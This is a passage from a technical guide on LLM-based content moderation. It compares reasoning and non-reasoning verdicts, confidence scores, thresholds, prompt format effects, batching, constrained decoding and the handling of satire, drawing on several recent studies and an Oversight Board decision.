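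This explanation is not a result from *Reasoning's Razor*. Chegini and colleagues did not average scores over many reasoning chains, so their experiments can't show how much recall averaging would recover.

Na's results suggest that averaging scores over several reasoning chains might do little to make them less extreme in some models. If nearly every chain leads to the same wrong verdict with the same certainty, the average will be just as extreme as a single score. When Na had a reasoning model write several analyses of each text and took the majority verdict, about 5% of verdicts changed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a later study of a model that handles both text and images, found that a fresh analysis changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Both models had been trained on reasoning that supports a given label, though, and a general-purpose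 model may vary more.

### Asking for certainty

Chegini and colleagues instructed models to answer "unsafe" only when their certainty was above a threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. With a 90% threshold and reasoning on, recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Without reasoning, the instruction improved recall less or not at all.

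The researchers set a new threshold for each version of the prompt, so lowering every score equally would not have changed recall. The instruction must have changed which texts scored highest, perhaps by making the analysis less likely to rely on remote possibilities, although the experiment doesn't show how.

The certainty instruction didn't close the gap overall. In the main experiment, QwQ's recall on ToxicChat was 49.7% with reasoning off and no such instruction. With reasoning on, it was 19.3%, about two points below the baseline used here, so a gain of two or three points from a certainty instruction would mean little.

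Asking the model to argue both sides helped less. Chegini and colleagues had Llama-3-8B list reasons why a text might be safe and reasons why it might be unsafe before giving a label. On AegisSafetyTest, this raised recall at the 1% limit from 15.9% to about 21%, whichever side came first, but recall was still below the 44.0% reached without reasoning.

### Averaging the two modes

A more successful remedy was to average two scores for each text, one given with reasoning and one without. If two texts both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.90 and 0.40 without it, their averages are about 0.95 and 0.70, so a threshold can separate them again.

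Chegini and colleagues demonstrated this method mainly on hallucination detection, which means deciding whether the document a chatbot was given supports its answer. The table shows QwQ's results, in percent, for the whole task and for two of its six datasets.

| Measure | No reasoning | Reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all datasets | 81.4 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Recall at 1%, all datasets | 51.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
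| Recall at 1%, CovidQA | 26.6 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| Recall at 1%, PubMedQA | 54.0 | 23.6 | 55.0 |

On CovidQA, reasoning greatly improved recall when false alarms were limited to 1%. QwQ wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the correct answers at the default threshold, so the threshold barely had to rise to meet that limit. On PubMedQA it wrongly flagged 27.6%, and recall collapsed when the threshold was raised enough to meet the limit. Both datasets involve checking an answer against a source, so the type of task alone doesn't explain the difference. A team whose reasoning prompt already raises very few false alarms may lose no recall under a strict limit.

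On the safety texts, averaging mostly kept the advantages of both modes without improving on them. With Qwen2.5-14B, Chegini and colleagues got an accuracy of 81.8%, nearly matching the accuracy with reasoning, and a recall at 1% of 33.9%, slightly above that of either mode. With Qwen2.5-32B, averaging gave a recall of 33.0%, below the 36.1% without reasoning. These figures cover only the ordinary chat models. They omit the reasoning models, which had lost more recall and so most needed a remedy.

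Averaging also requires an extra call for each post. For a team that already uses reasoning, this adds little compute because the extra call doesn't write an analysis. A team that doesn't use reasoning would have to generate a full analysis of every post, and would gain little recall on the safety texts.

### Label probability or stated confidence

When label probabilities aren't available, the obvious substitute is to ask the model to write a confidence figure in its answer. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) could record only the verdict and stated confidence of gpt-5.4-mini, because OpenAI's interface hides the model's label probabilities.

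Chegini and colleagues compared the two scores on QwQ, using the prompt that asks for a label and a confidence between 0 and 100. The figures are recall at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over the safety sets.

| Score | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, label probability was clearly better than stated confidence. With reasoning, the two had almost the same average, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine sets. On OpenAI's moderation data, it caught 29.0% of harmful texts, against 6.7% for label probability. But it caught none on four other sets, so it is risky to use with a strict limit.

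The zeros probably occur because the confidence figures are too coarse. Suppose a model marks 3% of harmless texts "unsafe" with a confidence of 95 and never gives a higher number. A threshold of 95 then flags 3% of harmless texts, and any higher threshold flags no texts at all, harmful or harmless, so no threshold flags just 1% of harmless texts. The two scores rank QwQ's texts in broadly similar order, so the problem is mainly that many texts tie at the highest confidence.

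In Hu's study, stated confidence was better calibrated than label probability for all six general-purpose models. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The models judged about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and gave their verdicts without reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.19 for stated confidence and 0.37 for label probability.

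Label probability was still better at ranking verdicts, again for all six models. Good ranking matters more than good calibration to a platform choosing a threshold or a review queue. When Hu set aside the half of Gemma-2-9B's verdicts with the lowest label probability, as a platform might to send them to human reviewers, the error rate among the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%.

Calibration is also easy to repair afterwards. Temperature scaling converts the score p to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts the result back:

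adjusted log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

The best value of T for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62. Choosing T for each model on labelled texts cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But the adjustment keeps the texts in the same order, so it can't restore recall lost at the 1% limit.

If a provider hides label probabilities, a team can also run the prompt several times and use the share of "violates" verdicts as a score. Hu found that agreement among five answers ranked errors less well than label probability did. Five runs can produce only six scores, so this method has the same problem with ties as stated confidence. Reaching a 1% limit would probably take many more runs.

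### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have found the same weakness in other reasoning models, although most compare them with models of a different design. Na trained a small classifier that scores a text without generating any words. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while a model trained to reason caught 10.1%. The two models also differ in architecture and size. Na later found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning model for text and images were practically 0 or 1, and that the model kept only about a tenth of its recall at the 1% limit.

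*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested models released this year on conversations between users and chatbots. It gave a written safety policy to every model that could accept one and ran the reasoning models at their highest effort setting. It allowed up to 5% false positives, a looser limit than in the Apple study.

On users' requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5% at its default threshold, close to the 88.8% of Iris, the researchers' own classifier. But at the 5% limit, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, while Iris caught 78.6%. On chatbots' replies, GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-highest F1 but caught only 48.3% of harmful replies at the limit, while Iris caught 93.2%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute this to scores that cluster near 0 and 1.

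Iris had some advantages, since its developers trained it on the same policy and ran the comparison on their own benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B, another general-purpose model, caught 66.1% of harmful requests at the limit, more than any of the specialised safety models except Iris. The results show that high F1 doesn't guarantee good recall at a low false positive rate but, unlike the Apple experiments, they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

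Models that don't reason can be overconfident too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, a safety model that gives its verdict directly, ranks unsafe texts well but makes many errors with confidence above 90%. All six general-purpose models in Hu's study were overconfident when they didn't reason.

One of Hu's comparisons favours reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrongly flagged 17%. The reasoning version was also better calibrated, and its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones more reliably. The original model was so prone to false alarms that almost any change might have improved it, and Hu didn't measure recall at 1% false positives. Still, the result is a reason for a platform to test both modes on its own posts, at a false positive rate it can accept, before switching reasoning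 off.

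## Choosing the form of the answer

After a team has settled its policy and decided whether the model should reason, it has to choose the form of the answer. It can ask for a label or a number, ask one or several questions about each post, send posts singly or in batches, and request a confidence figure or leave it out. None of these choices changes the rule, but they do change verdicts, in some models by more than ten percentage points.

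### Twelve prompts for the same tweets

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. The definitions stayed the same in every prompt, and three other features varied:

- The two questions came in separate prompts, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first.
- Each prompt contained one tweet or a batch of six.
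- The model gave its labels alone or added a confidence figure from 0 to 100% to each.

Combining these gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 task designs. Each model ran every design three times, which produced about 756,000 labels for each question. The models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, and two models from Mistral.

When a model repeated the same design, its labels barely changed, with a median kappa of 0.91 across the three runs. The researchers then compared each model's majority label from the three runs between designs, and the median kappa fell to 0.76. Taking the majority removes most of the random variation, so the drop comes mainly from the differences between designs. Agreement with the majority of human labellers was lower still, at 0.54.

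Rerunning one prompt would not have revealed the problem. Two teams with different but equally sensible prompts would each have found their own labels highly repeatable, even though the two sets of labels differed. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Part of that range is due to the models, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

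The next table gives the effect of each choice in percentage points. The averages cover all seven models, and the ranges run from the model with the lowest effect to the one with the highest.

| Change to the prompt | Offensive: average | Offensive: range | Hate: average | Hate: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offensive first | +2.7 | −0.1 to +6.8 | +2.3 | −5.5 to +11.7 |
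| Both questions together, hate first | +1.1 | −2.2 to +5.0 | −0.7 | −8.8 to +3.8 |
| Confidence figure requested | +2.3 | −0.3 to +4.6 | −1.0 | −12.3 to +2.7 |
| Batches of six | −5.9 | −20.0 to +0.3 | +1.8 | −4.2 to +11.0 |

The effects on individual models often differ from the averages. Batching raised hate speech labels in three models and lowered them in four. Asking for confidence lowered hate speech labels by one point on average, but only because Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, dropped by 12.3 points. The other six rose by 0.9 points on average. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect of batching on offensive language also shrinks from 5.9 points to 3.5. It was the only model whose labels often differed between runs when nothing had changed, with an average kappa of 0.46.

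Bigger or newer models didn't always label more consistently. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent, with an average kappa of 0.84 between designs, but Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.68, less than GPT-4o-mini's 0.79. Even GPT-5.4 changed its majority label between designs for about one tweet in seven.

### How wide the margin of error becomes

When a researcher estimates the share of tweets that are offensive from a sample of 3,000, the usual margin of error covers only sampling variation. Reiter and colleagues calculated how much the margin widens when it also covers variation across runs, task designs and models. All figures are in percentage points, and each margin includes the sources of variation in the rows above it.

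| Source of variation | Offensive: standard deviation | Offensive: 95% margin so far | Hate: standard deviation | Hate: 95% margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tweets were drawn | 0.75 | ±1.5 | 0.86 | ±1.7 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | ±1.6 | 0.38 | ±1.8 |
| Task design | 5.60 | ±11.1 | 5.72 | ±11.4 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | ±12.8 | 6.93 | ±17.7 |

The standard deviations combine as squares, because it is variances that add up. For offensive language, the total is

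√(0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25²) ≈ 6.5

and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of about 12.8 points. The task design row includes both a design's average effect and the way that effect differs from model to model. For hate speech, the average share was about a third, so a margin of 17.7 points covers anything from one tweet in six to one in two.

Reiter and colleagues also express this as the ratio of total variance to sampling variance, which was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. These ratios depend on the sample size, because drawing more tweets shrinks the sampling variance but leaves the effect of the design unchanged. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, the ratio for offensive language would be only about 8 or 9, even though the models would be just as sensitive to the prompt.

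The wide margins also apply to someone who picks a model and a design with no reason to prefer one over another. A platform that keeps one prompt and one model, and only wants to know whether hate speech has risen since last month, is in a better position, because the design's effect largely cancels out if it is the same in both months. The effect may differ if the mix of posts has changed.

Human labellers are sensitive to the form of the question too. An earlier project collected 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets using five versions of the labelling task. Across these versions, the standard deviation was 3.3 points for the share labelled offensive and 2.7 points for the share labelled hateful. None of the versions asked for confidence, so the fair comparison is with the six model designs that also didn't. The standard deviations for those designs were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and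 1.9 times the human figures. These ratios are rough because the human and model versions weren't identical.

Testing an answer format on people doesn't show how it will affect a model. Putting the two questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that models labelled offensive by 2.7 points.

Earlier experiments showed that wording and reasoning can each change verdicts, but Reiter and colleagues kept the wording constant and didn't ask for reasoning. They also used only one temperature setting (which controls how random a model's choice of words is) and tested no model from Anthropic or Google. The models called roughly four in five of the tweets offensive, so the collection was full of borderline language. On a platform where most posts are plainly harmless, the same changes in answer format would probably have less effect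 on the overall share of posts called offensive.

### A label or a number

If a model answers with numbers, a platform can move the threshold later without rewriting the prompt, but an earlier experiment suggests that asking a model to write them lowers accuracy. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (preprint 2024, published 2025), Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 16 prompts, covering every combination of four choices. Each prompt either defined the category or didn't, asked for a label or for a probability for each label, requested an explanation or didn't, and was either full-length or shortened.

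Three models from 2023 or earlier answered each prompt: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B. For toxicity, they labelled 3,480 social media comments. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight prompts that share each feature.

| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition added | 69.5 → 73.1 | 82.7 → 81.1 | 31.4 → 24.2 |
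| Numerical scores in place of a label | 74.0 → 68.6 | 85.1 → 78.8 | 17.7 → 37.7 |
| Explanation requested | 71.3 → 71.2 | 82.7 → 81.1 | 32.3 → 23.2 |
| Prompt shortened | 73.4 → 69.2 | 85.4 → 78.5 | 31.9 → 23.7 |

Asking for scores lowered the two better models' performance by five or six points, and shortening the prompt lowered it by about as much. The definition helped only ChatGPT. PaLM 2's figures for definitions and explanations are identical to two decimal places, which may be an error in the published table.

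Falcon's results are of little use. It did much worse than random guessing because it called most comments toxic, 78% of them without an explanation and 92% with one. Using scores doubled its accuracy, but a model this inaccurate could improve for almost any reason.

The same choices had different effects on the other tasks, most clearly on sentiment. ChatGPT called 20% of film reviews neutral when it wasn't asked for an explanation and 54% when it was. The request itself evidently changed the answer, since the explanation seems to have come after the label. The same request hardly changed ChatGPT's accuracy on toxicity. A team therefore can't assume that a prompt feature that was harmless on one task will be harmless on another.

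All three models are obsolete, and newer ones follow numerical instructions better. A team can also use the probability the model assigns to a label instead of asking it to write a number, but the form of the question still matters.

Mazzoni and Failla compared two forms of answer using Jev and Laya, models that return an answer without writing text. Each can either pick one of two options or give the probability that a statement is true. The models had to separate offensive posts from normal ones in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. The two forms ask logically the same question, but Laya caught 6.1% of the offensive posts when picking an option and 70.1% when giving a probability, with anything above 0.5 counted as offensive. Its overall accuracy was similar, at 59.6% and 56.1%, because the probability form also flagged many more normal posts. Jev caught 90.7% in one form and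 94.4% in the other, so this is a weakness of some models and not of the method.

A threshold of 0.5 isn't necessarily the best one. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples and applied them to new texts. For attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions, the best threshold for Jev was 0.85, and F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83. For toxicity in the same conversations, F1 rose by less than one point and still rounded to 0.79. A separate threshold for each question is therefore worth trying, but it won't always help much.

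### One question or several

Many platforms want to check a post for several things, such as hate, sexual content and threats. Asking about all of them in one prompt takes less computation, because the model processes the policy and the post only once. But if the model generates its answers as text, the first answer becomes part of the input for the second.

That can affect the second answer in either direction. After writing "offensive", a model might be more likely to add "hateful", or it might treat the two labels as alternatives and label the tweet only as offensive. The results of Reiter and colleagues fit both patterns. When the offensive language question came first, Mistral Large 3 labelled 11.7 points more tweets as hateful than it did with separate prompts, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 5.5 points fewer. The experiment doesn't show why the two models differ.

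Jev avoids this because it answers every question about a post independently, but this independence can make it overestimate how many labels apply. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev tasks in which it judged up to 28 labels for one text, most of them rare. Its average probability for "yes" was 0.21, but "yes" was correct only 4% of the time. A person who had already ticked two emotions for a short comment would hesitate to tick ten more, whereas Jev judges each label as if it were the only one. Higher thresholds for "yes" removed much of the resulting error, raising F1 from 0.50 to 0.75 on a set of unfair contract terms with eight labels.

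The ten-question checklist described earlier did much better than a single question about hate speech, though splitting the question wasn't the only difference between them. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested checklists on 14 models that return answers without text, but the task was judging the quality of chatbot replies, not moderation. On a test of whether replies follow instructions, the checklist raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker models, but only one of the five strongest improved significantly. If moderation is similar, a checklist is most worth the extra questions with a weaker model.

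The list of permitted answers also affects the result. Mazzoni and Failla asked Jev which of a Reddit community's rules, if any, a comment had broken. Half of the comments had broken one. In one version, the options were all of the community's rules. In another, they were only the rules that appeared in a set of past decisions. Both versions also included the option "no rules broken".

| Jev's result | All rules listed | Only rules with past cases |
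|---|---|---|
| Correct answer overall | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Correct rule found, among violations | 35.3% | 24.1% |
| Harmless comments passed | 61.4% | 85.3% |

The shorter list scored higher overall, but Jev found fewer violations with it. A model can't choose a rule that isn't on the list, and with fewer rules to choose from, it passed more comments. For comparison, a system that always answered "no rules broken" would have scored 50%.

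### Batches and long inputs

Batching saves a lot of money because the policy is usually much longer than the post, and a batch of six includes it once instead of six times. Reiter and colleagues paid $12.33 to have GPT-5.4 label each of the 3,000 tweets three times when they sent the tweets one at a time, and $3.09 when they sent them in batches.

With batching, five of the seven models applied fewer offensive language labels, while GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 hardly changed. One plausible reason is that a mild insult may look harmless beside a vicious one. In the sample prompts that Reiter and colleagues printed, the version for single tweets has one worked example, which is offensive but not hateful, and the batched version adds a hateful one. This extra example may explain some of the effect on hate speech labels, since examples strongly influenced verdicts in the experiments on definitions.

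Batching also makes a verdict harder to reproduce. If a user appeals and a moderator reruns the prompt with only that user's post in it, the answer may differ because the other five posts are gone. Reiter and colleagues kept the same tweets together throughout, so they didn't measure how much the other posts in a batch affect a verdict.

Models do worse with longer lists. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The researchers varied the length of the list, the share of harmful sentences and their position, and repeated each setting 128 times with a new random selection of sentences.

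To test for dilution, they held the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell as the list grew. The models still flagged roughly the right number of sentences but picked the wrong ones more often, so a moderator who checked only the totals would not have noticed the decline.

The position of the harmful sentences in the list also affected recall, which for Llama-3 was highest when they were in the first third and lowest when they were in the last third. Openly harmful sentences were easier to find than those that only implied something harmful.

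When the models judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many. On the toxic comment dataset, Llama-3 caught 98% of the toxic comments but flagged 37% of all comments, when only 11% were toxic. When it judged comments in lists, it flagged a share much closer to 11%. When harmful sentences made up only 5 to 10% of the text, the models scored slightly higher with lists than with single sentences on two of the three datasets. A list seems to show the model what is normal, but it also leads the model to miss some harmful sentences.

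These sentences were random and unrelated. In a real thread, earlier comments can help to explain later ones or distract from them, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger. The models were also small, but long inputs are still difficult for some much newer models. On such inputs, Subramanian found that the strongest of the 14 text-free models was 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

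For a long document, it is safer to split the text into passages and have the model judge each one with enough surrounding text to make sense of it. A team that batches short posts to save money should at least compare a few hundred batched verdicts with verdicts on the same posts judged one at a time before relying on batching.

### Asking for a confidence figure

A confidence figure is meant to show which verdicts need a second look, and it adds little to the bill, about 14% for GPT-5.4 with single tweets. But asking for it changes some of the verdicts. In six of the seven models, the request raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points. A team that adds the figure to an existing prompt should therefore test the prompt again, even if it plans to ignore the figure.

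The confidence score also depends on the rest of the design. All seven models gave lower scores when the tweets came in batches, by 6.6 points on average for offensive language. Suppose a platform tests its classifier on single posts and decides to send every verdict with a confidence below 85 to a human. If it then switches to batches, many verdicts that used to score 90 will score about 83, and the review queue will grow even though the posts are no harder to classify.

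Reiter and colleagues then compared the model's stated confidence in a label with how often that label agreed with another label of the same tweet. The average gap was 5 to 6 points when the other label came from the same model under a different design, and 7 to 10 points when it came from another run of the same design. When the other label came from an individual person, the gap was 22 points for offensive language and 16 for hate speech. Stated confidence is therefore a better predictor of what the model would answer if asked again than of whether a person would agree.

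The researchers conclude that filtering out low-confidence labels can't replace a comparison of designs, but their figures may support a milder view. Low confidence points to many of the tweets whose label changes between designs, at least in the better models. The researchers measured how well it identifies these tweets using the AUC introduced earlier, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 reached 0.93 for both kinds of label, and the other models ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. However, the measurement used each tweet's average confidence, and the figure from a single answer may be less informative.

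Jev's confidence is also useful in practice. Mazzoni and Failla gave it posts from the social network Bluesky, each with five similar posts and their past verdicts. Jev classified 87% of the posts correctly. On the 72% of posts where its confidence was at least 0.8, it was right 94% of the time. Laya's confidence was no help, because its most confident verdicts were slightly less accurate than the rest. It is less clear whether such confidence scores can support automatic removal, since stated confidence did badly when the limit on false alarms was strict.

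### Free text or a fixed format

Software has to extract the verdict from the model's answer, and when the model can write freely, some answers won't be in a form the software can use. Atreja and colleagues got usable toxicity answers more than 99% of the time from ChatGPT and PaLM 2, but only about 88% of the time from Falcon. In one case, Falcon returned a string of invented slogans from "trump2020" to "trump2026". The researchers left unusable answers out of the accuracy figures, so a prompt could score as accurate even if it produced no verdict for many posts.

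Newer models still make mistakes when the answer format is complicated. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, about 2% of the requested confidence figures were missing. For offensive language, nearly all the missing figures came from the batched prompts, where the model had to write up to twelve labels and twelve numbers in the right order.

Constrained decoding prevents such failures. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. For a one-word label, this is

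P(label, constrained) = P(label) / total P of all permitted labels

If the model was already going to give a permitted label, the total probability of those labels is close to 1, and limiting the model to them changes almost nothing. Deußer and colleagues checked this with two ordinary open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, which they told to reply with only the code of an option. In the median case, the permitted codes already had 99.7% of the probability for Qwen and practically 100% for Gemma. For 99% of the questions, they had at least 93%. Limiting such a model to its options can hardly reduce its accuracy.

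Constraining the model to fixed labels can hide a problem when it would most likely have given some other response. Suppose that, without the constraint, it has a 90% chance of refusing to discuss a post full of slurs, a 6% chance of answering "violates" and a 4% chance of answering "does not violate". Under the constraint, the probability of "violates" becomes 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%. The platform receives a verdict with no sign that the two labels together had only a 10% chance. A team with access to the probabilities can record this total before rescaling and send posts with a low total to a human. A team without access can add an option such as "cannot decide".

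If a strict JSON format with several fields starts with the label, the model can't first write out the reasoning that many models produce unasked. If accuracy falls after a switch to strict JSON, the cause may therefore be the missing reasoning rather than the JSON syntax. Putting an analysis field before the label would show which is responsible. Neither Reiter and colleagues nor Atreja and colleagues compared free with enforced formats, so their experiments did not measure how strict JSON affects accuracy in moderation.

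### Models that return no text at all

Jev, which the company TypeSafe launched in September 2026, answers only in fixed formats. A request contains a text and one or more typed questions. Each question can ask for one of up to 255 options, a position on a scale of two to ten described levels, or the probability that a statement is true. Users therefore don't have to extract the answer from generated text or handle answers that break the format. Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than $10, and each took about a third of a second.

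Jev is good at moderation tasks. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it classified 87.8% correctly, compared with 83.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 80.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. On ToxicChat, its F1 for toxicity was 0.79, and Qwen's was 0.78. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data. Deußer and colleagues suspect that the data included some well-known test questions, because Jev did implausibly well on a set of mathematics problems, and they advise caution about other old English-language benchmarks.

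The researchers obtained Qwen's scores by asking an ordinary model for a single code and reading the probabilities, without generating any text. A team that runs its own open model can therefore get typed answers of nearly the same quality without buying a special product.

The format does not ensure a correct verdict. Laya is a very small open model, with about 421 million parameters according to *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026). When Mazzoni and Failla had it choose between "safe" and "unsafe" for the Bluesky posts without any past cases, it was right 46.5% of the time. Calling every post safe would have been right 70% of the time. Jev was right 84.0% of the time on the same task.

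These models also can't work through a difficult case in writing. Subramanian found that the best text-free model scored 84.6% on a test of whether chatbot answers are correct, while GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. That test includes problems with definite solutions, where reasoning helps most, so the gap on moderation is probably smaller, though it may be larger for posts whose meaning the reader has to work out.

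## When satire, quotation and reclaimed slurs are flagged

Satirists often ridicule bigots by speaking in their voice, so their posts contain the words that a hate speech rule forbids. The same thing happens when someone quotes an insult to answer it, or when members of a minority greet each other with a slur that outsiders use against them. Under the surface-wording criterion described earlier, all these posts are unsafe, although none of the speakers holds the view that the words express. A platform that wants to keep such posts has to write an exception into its policy that requires the model to judge the speaker's stance as well as the words.

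### What a satire exception asks of a moderator

In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a comment with a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating character can't decide which of two buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Two moderators each decided that the comment broke a rule, but they chose different rules. Facebook removed the comment and, after an appeal, classified it as hate speech because the second button's text described an ethnic group as terrorists.

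The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Facebook, reversed the removal in its *“Two buttons” meme* decision (2021). Most members read the meme as attacking the Turkish government for denying a genocide while also justifying it. They applied Facebook's exception for repeating hate speech in order to condemn it, and thought the meme might also qualify under a satire exception that Facebook had not included in its published rules.

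To interpret the words on the buttons, the majority relied on the flag, Turkey's official position, a "thinking face" emoji above the picture and the usual purpose of the meme, which is to expose a contradiction. A model given only the text of the two buttons would have had no sign that the author rejected either statement.

A minority of the Board thought the user might have agreed with the statements, and argued that satire can be ambiguous but its target should be clear. The majority answered that satire loses its effect if satirists must state what they mean. Whoever writes a policy has to choose between these views, because the prompt must specify what the model should do when the intention is unclear.

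Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy now includes the satire exception. It covers content that would otherwise break the rules, but only if the post satirises the offending parts, or puts them in someone else's mouth, so as to ridicule or criticise them. An invented post shows what that adds. Suppose the rule bans allegations that people of some nationality are criminals, and someone writes:

> Man who has never met a Norwegian confirms that all Norwegians are thieves, citing a strong feeling.

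Without the exception, the model only has to look for an allegation about a nationality. "All Norwegians are thieves" is one, so "violates" is a reasonable verdict. The post attributes the allegation to someone else, but the rule doesn't specify whether that matters.

With the exception, the model also has to work out whose opinion this is and how the post treats it. The opinion is the man's, and the post makes him look foolish, since he has never met a Norwegian and his only evidence is a feeling. The post mocks him rather than Norwegians, so it does not violate the policy.

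The exception shouldn't protect "Only joking, but all Norwegians are thieves, haha." This post has more obvious signs of humour than the first, but the author makes the allegation directly and nothing in the post mocks it. A model that treats the exception as "jokes are allowed" will allow both posts. Some posts can't be classified from the text alone. "Finally, a man brave enough to say that all Norwegians are thieves. Give him a medal" could be satire or sincere praise, depending on which account posted it.

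Meta's response to the Board suggests that it found such judgements hard. Its *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide* (2023) records that in June 2021 the company promised regional and specialist teams a new framework for assessing satire, but said it could not immediately extend the work to its ordinary moderators. The academics, comedians and journalists it consulted had said that "intent is key", that intent is hard to assess, and that the reviewer should know the culture. A satire clause in a prompt therefore gives a model a task that Meta reserved for specialists at the time.

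The mockery can also be a very small part of the post. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) describes an Instagram post in which Elon Musk replies "Looking into this" to a thread of absurd claims, including that Hitler didn't hate Jews. Meta removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations. Everything before the reply would break the rules if someone posted it sincerely.

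### How models handle jokes

Few studies directly measure how often moderation models flag satire. The closest is *SarcasTraps* (2026), which tests hate speech detection on sarcastic Turkish posts. Of 107 sarcastic posts that were not hateful, at least one of two language models flagged 77, and both flagged 46. The two models raised 123 false alarms in total, an average false positive rate of about 57%. Many of the posts were sarcastic political comments or criticism.

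Classifiers trained on labelled examples made the opposite mistake on the same collection, passing sarcastic posts that were hateful. The two language models caught more of those posts but also raised many more false alarms. The 57% comes from 107 posts, two models and one language, so it is a poor guide to the figure for an English-language platform, though it is high enough to justify a test.

*Moderating Harm* (2025), a study of cyberbullying in YouTube comments, gives examples of wrongly flagged comments but doesn't report how often they occur. Claude and Gemini flagged remarks such as saying another user "ain't even real", a common joke in meme culture. Models also mistook "You just gonna act like nothing happened?" for aggression.

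A satire exception only works if the model can recognise satire. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested that skill on its own by asking models whether sentences that mix languages were satirical. The table gives error rates in percent for models that were given no labelled examples and were not asked to reason.

| Model | Ordinary sentences called satire | Satire missed | Average |
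|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0 | 1.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.5 | 11.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.6 | 19.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.8 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.5 | 10.1 | 29.3 |

GPT-6 Luna misses far less satire than GPT-5 mini, but it also labels many more ordinary sentences as satire, so the average error is nearly the same. The main difference is that the newer model answers "satire" more often. In moderation, this tendency would excuse sincere hate whenever the policy protects satire. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. With that prompt, Gemma 4 31B labeled 44.9% of ordinary sentences as satire. None of these results came from a moderation task, and a model may be less likely to label an openly hateful sentence as satire.

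Older evidence also shows models excusing humour. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) reviewed 200 of GPT-4's mistakes on comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them false alarms and half misses. Two people sorted the mistakes by cause, with good agreement (kappa = 0.85).

| Cause of false alarms | Share | Cause of misses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language in a harmless comment | 34% | Attack not recognised | 45% |
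| Reviewers agreed with GPT-4 | 28% | Sarcasm or humour | 23% |
| Tone | 13% | Taken for an opinion | 22% |
| Sexual content | 10% | Neutral wording | 7% |
| Stereotype | 8% | | |

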